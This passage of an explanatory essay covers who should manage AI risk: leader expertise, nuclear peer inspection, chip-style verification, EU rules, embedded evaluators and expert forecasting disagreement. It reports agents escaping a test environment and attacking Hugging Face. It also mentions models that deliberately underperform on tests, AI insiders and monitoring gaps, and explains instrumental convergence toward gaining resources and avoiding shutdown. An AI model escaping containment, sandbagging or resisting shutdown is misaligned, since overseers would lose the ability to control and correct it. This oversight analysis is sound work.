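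Goodall's explanation is that people who have done the core work themselves know what good work looks like, so they set sensible standards, hire better specialists and earn more trust from them. An expert leader at NASA might have realised at once that an eroded O-ring was a warning.

The hospital study covers a single point in time and only hospitals that were already among the best, and no one has assigned leaders to hospitals at random, so it can't show whether doctors make hospitals better or the best hospitals prefer to appoint doctors. The university study is stronger because it follows what happened after the appointment, but a university that hires a famous scholar to lead it has probably decided to invest in research anyway.

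More importantly, all these studies measure only ordinary performance. Basketball teams play dozens of games a season, so a coach soon learns what works, and a bad decision loses one game. A leader could be excellent by this standard and have no special ability to prevent an accident that happens once in 30 years.

Goodall's findings and the bank studies can both be right, because core expertise seems to help leaders achieve their goals. Doctors are experts in keeping patients alive and well, which also makes a hospital safe. But bankers' expertise is in earning returns from risk, so a board full of them may pursue those returns more skilfully.

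It isn't clear which of these an AI company resembles. Some AI companies have leaders with a research background, such as Dario Amodei at Anthropic. If these leaders' expertise is mainly in making models more capable, they may be more like the bankers. A leader who researched how models fail would be closer to the doctors, though no one has tested either comparison.

### Inspection by competitors

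The nuclear industry found a way to use expertise that depends less on who runs each company. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the accident mainly to poor diagnostic equipment in the control room. The first full study of reactor risk, published a few years earlier, had not considered that problem.

The American companies that operated reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year. It sends teams of experienced staff, some borrowed from other companies, to every plant about every two years. The teams watch people work, compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere and grade the plant. The chief executive has to hear the result, and other chief executives learn of it too. Bad grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

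Competitors rarely help each other like this, but nuclear operators had a strong reason to. Another serious accident anywhere in the country might have led the public to demand that every plant close. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the arrangement.

In this system, people who run reactors evaluate others who run reactors, and their findings go to someone with the power to act on them, so chief executives don't need to be nuclear engineers. At NASA, the engineers' warnings did not reach anyone with that power. The reactor inspectors also don't work for the plant they are grading, unlike the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. The inspectors' detailed reports are confidential, which encourages people to be frank but prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspectors are too lenient.

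American reactors have become more reliable since 1979, and none has melted down. It is hard to tell how much the inspections contributed, because the government tightened its own rules at the same time. The worldwide record is too short to settle the matter. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 5,000, where the early risk study had predicted 1 in 20,000. Two of the three, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, came in the first 4,000 reactor-years. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because even if the risk had never changed, there was about an 18% chance that at least two of the three would come so early.

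AI companies may have a similar reason to cooperate, since a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. However, they would have to let competitors' staff see how they build and test their most valuable models. Nuclear operators had less reason to keep secrets from each other, because most sold electricity in separate regions and didn't compete for customers.

### What business experience adds

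The most important thing that people who run companies bring to managing a hazard is the authority to stop dangerous work. Thiokol's engineers were right about the O-rings but lacked the authority to stop the Challenger launch. Executives also bring several practical skills that researchers and forecasters often lack.

One of these skills is controlling a budget. After Challenger, NASA's new safety office reported directly to the administrator, but Jones notes that the Columbia accident investigators found that safety work still depended on other programmes for its money. An experienced executive would know that people find it hard to criticise whoever pays for their work, and would fund the safety team separately to keep it independent.

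Managing suppliers is another relevant business skill. When Thiokol's engineers were struggling with the booster joint, they asked the company that made the rubber for advice. The company replied that it could not help because O-rings were not meant for such a use. Someone with experience buying critical parts should have recognised this as a reason to change the design. Thiokol tried makeshift repairs instead, and NASA kept flying the shuttle.

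Executives also decide whom to hire, what to reward and who is accountable. A manager who knows he will have to justify every waiver to the chief executive is less likely to sign six in a row. Leaders can encourage people to report bad news by promoting those who do, but they can just as easily teach everyone to keep quiet.

These skills help a leader carry out a safety policy, but having them doesn't mean she knows what the policy should be. Boeing's managers used the same authority to put up countdown clocks. The founders who rise to the top of an industry are also not a random sample, since many got there by taking risks that ruined other founders.

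### Huang's argument for not shipping

Jensen Huang thinks executives should use this authority to hold back products that aren't ready. He told the podcast host Ezra Klein, "don't ship the product". Companies that ship unsafe products are liable for the damage, and nobody is forcing AI companies to release anything. As Dina reports, Huang says Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI companies put 80% into making models more capable. He expects AI companies to reverse that balance, and thinks the computing power they spend on evaluation could grow tenfold. He also supports safety audits by outsiders.

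Much of this is good advice. It puts responsibility on the person who can stop the release and would commit a large, visible share of the budget to safety. Huang's percentages are his own rough figures, but even a move from 20% to 40% would double the share of effort AI companies put into testing.

According to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Klein challenged the argument by reminding Huang that OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They escaped during a test, so a rule against shipping unsafe products would not have stopped them. Huang replied that OpenAI should find the cause and fix its process, and that if a laboratory truly can't control its experiments, "we" have to shut it down. He promised that Nvidia would close if it ever lost control of its own technology.

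That reply goes much further than "don't ship" by accepting that an AI model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, and that someone other than the company may have to step in. Yet 龙 (2026) reports in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠* that Huang said at a conference the same month that a company could let AI improve itself internally as long as it tested the result before release. That test would come too late if the model got out during development.

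### Can engineers verify an AI model like a chip?

Chip designers start with a specification, an exact description of what the chip should do. For instance, it states what a division circuit must produce for every pair of numbers. Before manufacturing, verification engineers simulate the design on enormous numbers of inputs and compare the results with the specification. For some circuits, they can prove mathematically that the answer will be right for every possible input.

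Even chip companies' verification sometimes fails. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium chip was getting some divisions slightly wrong, and replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. But once he had found an error, nobody could dispute it, because every division has a correct answer. Intel also had to pay for the mistake itself, which gives a chip company a strong reason to spend heavily on verification, whereas a company whose AI caused a catastrophe would bear only a small part of the harm.

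No one can write a specification like that for a general AI model. "Be helpful but don't assist with anything dangerous" doesn't determine how the model should respond to every request, and sensible people disagree about many cases. Huang partly acknowledged this when he told Klein that an agent with an incompletely defined goal will naturally take the most direct route to it. Completing the definition is the hard part, and spending 80% of a budget won't accomplish that if nobody knows how to do it.

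Without a specification, testers have to try many cases and judge the results. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in 100,000 test conversations. By a standard statistical rule, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. If people use it a billion times a day, it could still give up to 30,000 dangerous answers daily. That limit applies only if the tests resemble real use, but some users will deliberately search for requests that make the model fail.

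Chip verification carries over much better to the systems around the model. Engineers can check a precise requirement such as "No program in this test environment may contact an outside computer." So Huang's approach fits containment, one of the two problems he saw in the OpenAI incident, far better than it fits getting agents to pursue their goals in acceptable ways.

The space shuttle's main engine was developed in a similar way to an AI model. Engineers usually test an aircraft engine's materials first, then its parts, and then the whole. NASA designed and assembled the shuttle engine all at once, so when turbine blades cracked, finding the cause was slow and expensive, and a fix could mean redesigning the engine. AI developers likewise train a whole model and then look for its faults. They can't test the part that will handle chemistry questions before adding it to the rest.

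Even testing every part wouldn't find every problem. Benjamin and colleagues point out that both shuttle accidents involved unexpected interactions between parts, such as foam from the fuel tank hitting the wing, which tests of separate systems tend to miss. Rocket engineers have mostly discovered these problems through failures. Across several kinds of rocket, the chance of losing one fell by half after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each fault after it appeared. AI companies can learn in the same way from small failures, including escapes from test environments, but not from a failure that nobody recovers from.

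The shuttle's flight software impressed Feynman more than any other part of it. Programmers checked each new line of code, then each section, then the complete system. A separate group then tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as serious enough to trace to its origin. They had found only about six such errors in the history of the programme. By the time of the Challenger accident, NASA's managers were suggesting cuts to the testing because it was expensive and seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history, but Feynman urged NASA to refuse. AI companies can copy the testing group's independence and its attitude to errors even where they have no specification to test against.

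## Which skills does managing AI risk call for, and who has them?

Independent testing, which Feynman admired in the shuttle's software group, is only one of the jobs involved in releasing an AI model safely. A hypothetical case helps show who could do the others. A company has trained a model that can work by itself for days, writing code and answering research questions, and wants to start selling it in three months.

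### One release, six kinds of work

The company begins with threat modelling, working out how the model could lead to serious damage. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, tells developers of the most advanced models to write scenarios for each major risk. The risks they must consider include biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. This step needs people who know the harm pathways, such as virologists and network defenders. If machine learning researchers do it alone, they may write "helps terrorists make a virus" and stop there. The testers then won't know which part of the work to ask the model about, and will probably use exam questions instead.

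Capability testing, where staff check whether the model can do what the scenarios describe, depends most on machine learning skill. A model's results vary a lot with the instructions and tools testers give it and how many attempts they allow. Suppose it completes one step of a cyberattack in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). An unskilled tester would therefore report that the model is safer than it is. The part of the EU code on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, tries to prevent this by requiring testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. It gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most tests and also requires testers to guard against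 models that deliberately underperform.

The security team must keep anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a copy without the safeguards. The code describes one kind of attacker as a group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It also lists AI models as possible insider threats. So the team needs experience in defending networks and enough knowledge of AI to distrust a program their own colleagues built. Without that knowledge, a team that can keep out foreign hackers may still contain its own test agents poorly, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

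Somebody then has to decide whether to release the model. Suppose the testers have found that it helps with a dangerous laboratory task that earlier models couldn't do, the security team wants six more weeks, and a competitor is launching on Tuesday. The decision maker needs to understand the results well enough to question them and have the authority to say no. A typical failure is to set the launch date first and then demand proof that the model is dangerous, instead of good evidence that it is safe.

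Monitoring after release needs statisticians and people who investigate abuse. Suppose customers hold 10 million conversations with the model each day, 100 of them dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will raise about 10,090 alarms a day, of which only 90 will be real. If nobody has planned for this, staff will get used to false alarms and start closing alarms without reading them.

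When something goes wrong, the company needs people who have handled emergencies, can reconstruct what happened and are authorized to withdraw the model at any hour without asking anyone. Under the EU code, a company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. An inexperienced team may have already deleted the records it needs. The code warns about this and calls on companies to start tracking relevant information before any serious incident happens.

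Machine learning skill helps with all of this work, but it is the most important skill only for capability testing. A company with excellent AI researchers could therefore still lack most of the people it needs.

### How hazard analysis differs from machine learning

Safety engineers have argued for years that AI developers are neglecting a separate discipline, system safety. Much of the argument comes from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who helped pioneer the field. Roel Dobbe applies her lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). One lesson is that a highly reliable system can still be unsafe. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably with its parts working as designed. A brief signal from the unfolding legs appears to have registered in the software as a landing, which made it shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Similarly, an AI model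 that follows instructions perfectly can be dangerous if a criminal is giving them.

Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. A hazard analyst starts from an unacceptable loss and works backwards to the hazards that make it possible, whereas a machine learning researcher typically measures how often a model gets things right and tries to raise that figure. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts Leveson's procedure for hazard analysis to AI. The analyst lists the losses and hazards, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the people. For each control, she asks what would happen if someone failed to use it, used it when they shouldn't, used it too early or too late, or stopped too soon or carried on too long. Then she looks for reasons each of these might happen.

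In the imaginary company, one hazard is an agent that can connect to computers outside the company while nobody is watching it, and one control is the night engineer's power to cut its connection. The engineer might fail to cut it because the alarm goes to an inbox that nobody reads at night, or cut it too late because the rules require a manager's permission. The company can fix both faults without any advance in machine learning, and the fixes will help no matter why the agent misbehaves.

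Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who worked on the risks of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, has argued that AI developers use "safety" to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. Safety engineers use it to mean whether a whole system, in a particular setting, can hurt someone. Dobbe makes a related complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report. The report, a large evidence review backed by many governments, includes organisations and human factors in its definition of system safety, but Dobbe thinks it still treats safety mainly as a technical problem.

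A machine learning researcher could reply that these methods were developed for machines with a known purpose, a difficulty Khlaaf also saw. Regulators can approve a driverless taxi for certain streets and certain weather, but the developer of a general model can't say where people will use it, so no one can list all the hazards. *From Silos to Systems* adds that the capabilities of AI systems can be probabilistic and spread across several parts, which makes hazards harder to identify and predict. A hazard analyst who knows little about AI could also make a basic mistake with the diagram, such as counting an AI model and the model that monitors it as two independent safeguards. A machine learning researcher would know that two copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things.

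The reply is right about the model but much weaker about the systems around it, as is the objection to verifying AI as engineers verify chips. A company can list its test environments, its alarms and the people who can shut the model down. Most of the evidence for hazard analysis still comes from other industries, and the method finds ways an accident could happen without estimating how likely each one is. But it costs little compared with training a model, and the faults it finds in alarms and permissions are worth fixing whatever one thinks about AI.

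### What official texts require of people

The EU code is unusually specific about who should do what. A board committee or another independent body oversees the management of severe risks. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. A further person, helped by internal auditors, tells the board whether the arrangements are good enough. The company must give these people enough money, staff, computing power and information.

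Under the code, teams that test models must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. Its suggested signs of a qualified person are a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published or widely used method for testing models, or three years' work in a relevant field. Companies must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially or operationally. A company can go without these evaluators if it searched early, failed to appoint any, and allows for the extra uncertainty. It can also go without them for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one it has shown to be safe.

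The code's list doesn't include a record of accurate reports. Suppose an evaluator reported last year that a model couldn't plan a cyberattack, and a hobbyist got it to do so a month later. The evaluator would meet the standard as easily as someone whose reports had proved accurate. Whoever hires evaluators could compare their old reports with what users later got the models to do. That would give the profession a track record it badly needs, much sooner than waiting for catastrophes would.

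The EU also has a scientific panel to advise its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general AI models. The European Commission asked applicants for a doctorate or equivalent experience, independence from every AI provider, and expertise in fields such as model evaluation, cybersecurity and risk assessment. Four-fifths of the members had to come from the EU or four neighbouring countries. The Commission appointed 60 people in June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and says most of them work in academia. The independence rule is sensible, but together these conditions exclude many of the people who have trained the most advanced models, most of whom work for American companies.

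The risk framework that the US standards agency, NIST, published in 2023 is less demanding. It is voluntary and says a team with varied disciplines, experience and backgrounds should inform decisions about AI risk. It also calls for regular assessments by outsiders or by staff who didn't build the system. But it covers everything from hiring software to medical AI, so it can't specify which disciplines a company needs. A company could satisfy it by consulting a lawyer and a designer about a risk that called for a virologist's expertise.

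### Government testers and accident investigators

Governments also need some of these skills to check what companies tell them. The table compares four public arrangements, including the NTSB, the American agency that investigates accidents, as a model from another field.

| Body | Where its expertise comes from | When it acts | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Specialists, some hired from AI companies | Before and after release | No |
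| EU AI Office | Its own staff and the 60-member panel | Mostly from release onwards | It can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model |
| US review of new models (2026) | National security agencies | Before release | No |
| NTSB | Its own investigators and staff from the companies involved | After an accident | No, it makes recommendations |

The British institute has the staff but lacks the power of the EU's AI Office. It recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by seeking them out, hiring quickly and paying far more than governments usually do, and the chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter praised it for this. In 2025 the same chairs thought the AI Office had too few technical staff and wanted its AI safety unit expanded to 100 people. They also said that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI.

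The American review described in Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) gives security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but only if companies agree. Officials may not be able to make good use of that access. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey of American national security professionals, one respondent complained of dependence on industry and "no independent capacity for evaluation". Others mentioned senior officials' lack of technical expertise. These were written comments, and the survey didn't test anyone's knowledge, but the respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers, who had little reason to make their own profession look bad.

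The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows how a small agency can use a company's knowledge while reaching its own conclusions. It has only a few hundred employees, so after an airline crash it asks the manufacturer, the airline and often the pilots' union to lend technical staff. An NTSB investigator leads each specialist group, which might cover engines, weather or human performance. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The outside staff help establish the facts, but the board alone decides the probable cause. By law, at least three of its five members must be qualified in fields such as safety engineering, human factors or accident reconstruction.

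Under the EU code, by contrast, an AI company analyses the root cause of its own incident and sends the result to the AI Office. An NTSB for AI could do this analysis more credibly. Its job would be harder than the NTSB's in one respect, because AI companies decide for themselves which records to keep, whereas airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash. It also couldn't replace testing before release, because it would act only after an accident.

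### Who should make the final decision?

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its stated duty was to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

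OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman but couldn't keep him from returning. It also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The case is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume, because a law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. No one knows whether the staff would have rebelled if the board had instead held back a model and published test results to explain why.

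In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Altman, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left it that September. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, became its chair, and the other members were a former head of the National Security Agency, a technology executive and a former Sony lawyer. They covered AI, security, business and law, but none had made a career in system safety or biology, so they would have to rely on others for those subjects. The committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that he couldn't say whether it had ever stopped one, so outsiders can't tell whether the company heeds the committee or the committee simply approves every release. The power to delay a launch would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and neither would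 Huang's rule against shipping unsafe products.

The person or committee with the final say needs to hear directly from the testers, have no pay or promotion that depends on the launch, and be able to stop internal experiments as well as sales. They don't need to know more than the specialists. Even if a company's own committee meets these conditions, it is weighing the company's profits against harm that would mostly fall on other people. That is a good reason to give a government the final say on the most dangerous models, provided it first hires people who can understand the test results.

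Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown. American AI companies now largely regulate themselves. Six of them signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are voluntary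 and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for legislation to go further. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, slower development overall, and embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei first suggested embedded evaluators in September, citing bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

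The case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is that they have usually tested a finished model shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use, which nobody can check by questioning the finished model. Apollo tests AI models and is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from the idea, but its argument is still good.

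Anthropic has already begun giving outside evaluators access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff also received desks and company equipment. It quotes Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to give up an audit. The comparison with banking will hold only if a law gives evaluators their access, because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

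There is some truth in the common objection to all outside oversight, that only the companies know enough to judge their own models. The companies have the unreleased models and the training records, and they employ most of the people who have built such systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that evaluators understand less about a company's systems than the company does, and says it wants to close that gap.

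But much of that gap exists because outsiders lack permission to see what companies hold. An experienced evaluator could read a training record if the company allowed it. Skill is harder to transfer, though the British institute has shown that governments can hire skilled people. Much of the knowledge needed for threat modelling, security and incident response was never exclusive to AI companies.

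Checking a claim also takes less knowledge than building a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to prove them false. If a company says its monitors cover every agent it runs, an evaluator can disprove the claim by finding one agent they miss. This works less well for a claim such as "the model has no hidden goals", which even the company doesn't know how to check properly.

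The more serious difficulty is that the people who know most about advanced models have usually worked for the companies that build them or have friends who do. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, which removes one conflict but not the social ties. A mixed team would help, with an evaluator from the AI industry working alongside a nuclear inspector or bank examiner who has no friends in the industry and is used to being disliked by the people they inspect.

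The first results show both the value and the limits of access. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know that they are taking the conclusions partly on trust. METR also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret it.

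## Why do informed people disagree so widely about AI catastrophe?

People who forecast AI catastrophe have much less evidence than Anthropic's researchers had, and even well-informed forecasters give probabilities that differ tenfold or a hundredfold.

The best-known comparison comes from the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament for superforecasters and experts. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the chance that it would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the median estimates.

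| Caused by AI before 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was widest on AI.

The two groups had four months to persuade each other and could earn money for good arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their existing views, especially when a bad score is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

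The pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits honest reasoning, since someone can expect AI to be manageable for a few years and dangerous after that. The superforecasters won't get a score for 2100 either, so they were just as free to keep their views.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk, or that the wrong experts had presented it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them.

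Participants explained their forecasts on a private forum. Every two weeks they also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

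| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The arguments had even less effect than the table suggests. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

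Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end of the project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics and the concerned group each listed the other side's best arguments and mostly got them right. But a reader commenting on the report noticed an important omission. The sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

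The study also selected people who were hard to persuade. The sceptics had kept their estimates low through four months of the XPT, so anyone the arguments had already persuaded would not have qualified. The result shows that informed people can still disagree after a long and serious discussion, but not how often such a discussion would change the mind of someone who hadn't yet formed a view.

### What would change their minds?

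Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and everyone made quick forecasts on the best 33, giving the chance that each event would happen by 2030 and the chance of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much each answer would be expected to narrow or widen the gap between the pair's estimates. The table gives the median pair's result for some of these questions.

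| Question about the years to 2030 | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | Narrows by 5.35% |
| Will two major powers be at war for at least a year? | Narrows by 2.11% |
| Will the computing power needed for a leading result in a major area of AI fall 100-fold within a month? | Narrows by 1.43% |
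| Will the median XPT superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | Narrows by 0.57% |
| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year? | Narrows by 0.09% |
| Will international agreements pause AI development for at least six months? | Widens by 1.48% |
| Will at least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | Widens by 10.33% |

The first question was one of the best the group found, and one pair shows why it would settle so little. The sceptic in this pair put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If METR didn't find them by the end of 2030, the concerned participant would come down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink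 to 19.2 points. The pair's combined forecast gave METR about a 22% chance of finding them:

Expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is only one point less than the original gap. (The 5.35% in the table differs slightly because it comes from a logarithmic measure.) Most of the expected agreement would come from the concerned group worrying less if several years passed without the finding.

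Small effects are partly unavoidable when one side starts with such a low estimate. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. But the sceptics would also change their estimates surprisingly little after events they thought very unlikely. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic would raise their estimated chance of catastrophe to only 1.3%.

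Progress in mathematics would change their forecasts even less. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. The Riemann proof suggests that both estimates were too low. But the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's median was slightly lower if it did. By their reasoning in 2023, the proof gives neither group much reason to change its view of the danger.

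The last row of the table shows how much each side relied on its own experts. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6% if the named safety researchers became much less worried, while most of the sceptics wouldn't change their estimates. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Relying on trusted experts in this way can be reasonable, because a change in their views suggests they have learned something. It also means that new evidence may reach the two groups through different people, who interpret it differently.

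The study didn't measure how people would react to several of these events together. Five surprises might close much more of the gap than one, although their effects would probably overlap.

### Agreement about AI, disagreement about harm

The sceptics were not sceptical about AI's abilities in the long run. Their median gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The concerned group's median was 88%. If catastrophe could come only from AI that powerful, we can divide each group's final estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of the capability:

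Concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

Sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

So almost all of the disagreement is about what happens once powerful AI exists. A machine learning expert could settle the capability question without bringing the two groups any closer to agreement.

The groups also expected the danger at very different times. The concerned group's median year for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected slow adoption, slow progress in robotics and a long list of tasks that would still need people. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with the concerned group's 4%. METR's trial with programmers and the history of driverless cars support the idea that practical effects come later than good test results. But those delays lasted years, and delays of that kind would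 not explain a gap of four centuries.

The groups disagreed less when they forecast over a longer period. They estimated the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the world's population or a collapse in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
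| Any time in the 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

This agreement is shallower than it looks, because the two groups were worried about partly different things. For the years before 2100, the sceptics' median forecast was a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a collapse in well-being, twice the concerned group's figure. Their median forecast that AI would deliberately cause extinction was 0.02%, compared with 12% in the concerned group. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast the year 3023, and many participants in both groups said that even their forecasts for this century were very uncertain.

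### Do the sceptics know less?

Many people who worry about AI believe that sceptics haven't learned the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this in a survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He asked how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

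Much of the case for AI catastrophe depends on "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. An AI that designs drugs and an AI that trades shares would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its task if somebody switched it off. So each might try to gain resources and avoid being shut down, even though nobody gave it either aim.

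Field's abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but in his results, that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard of it. That is still a striking lack of familiarity among people governments might consult about AI risk.

The least concerned experts also tended to be the least familiar with AI safety terms. For example, 41% of those who didn't know much about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well. But most of the relationships were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Overall, 77% of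 the experts agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and familiarity with instrumental convergence had almost no correlation (0.09) with agreeing.

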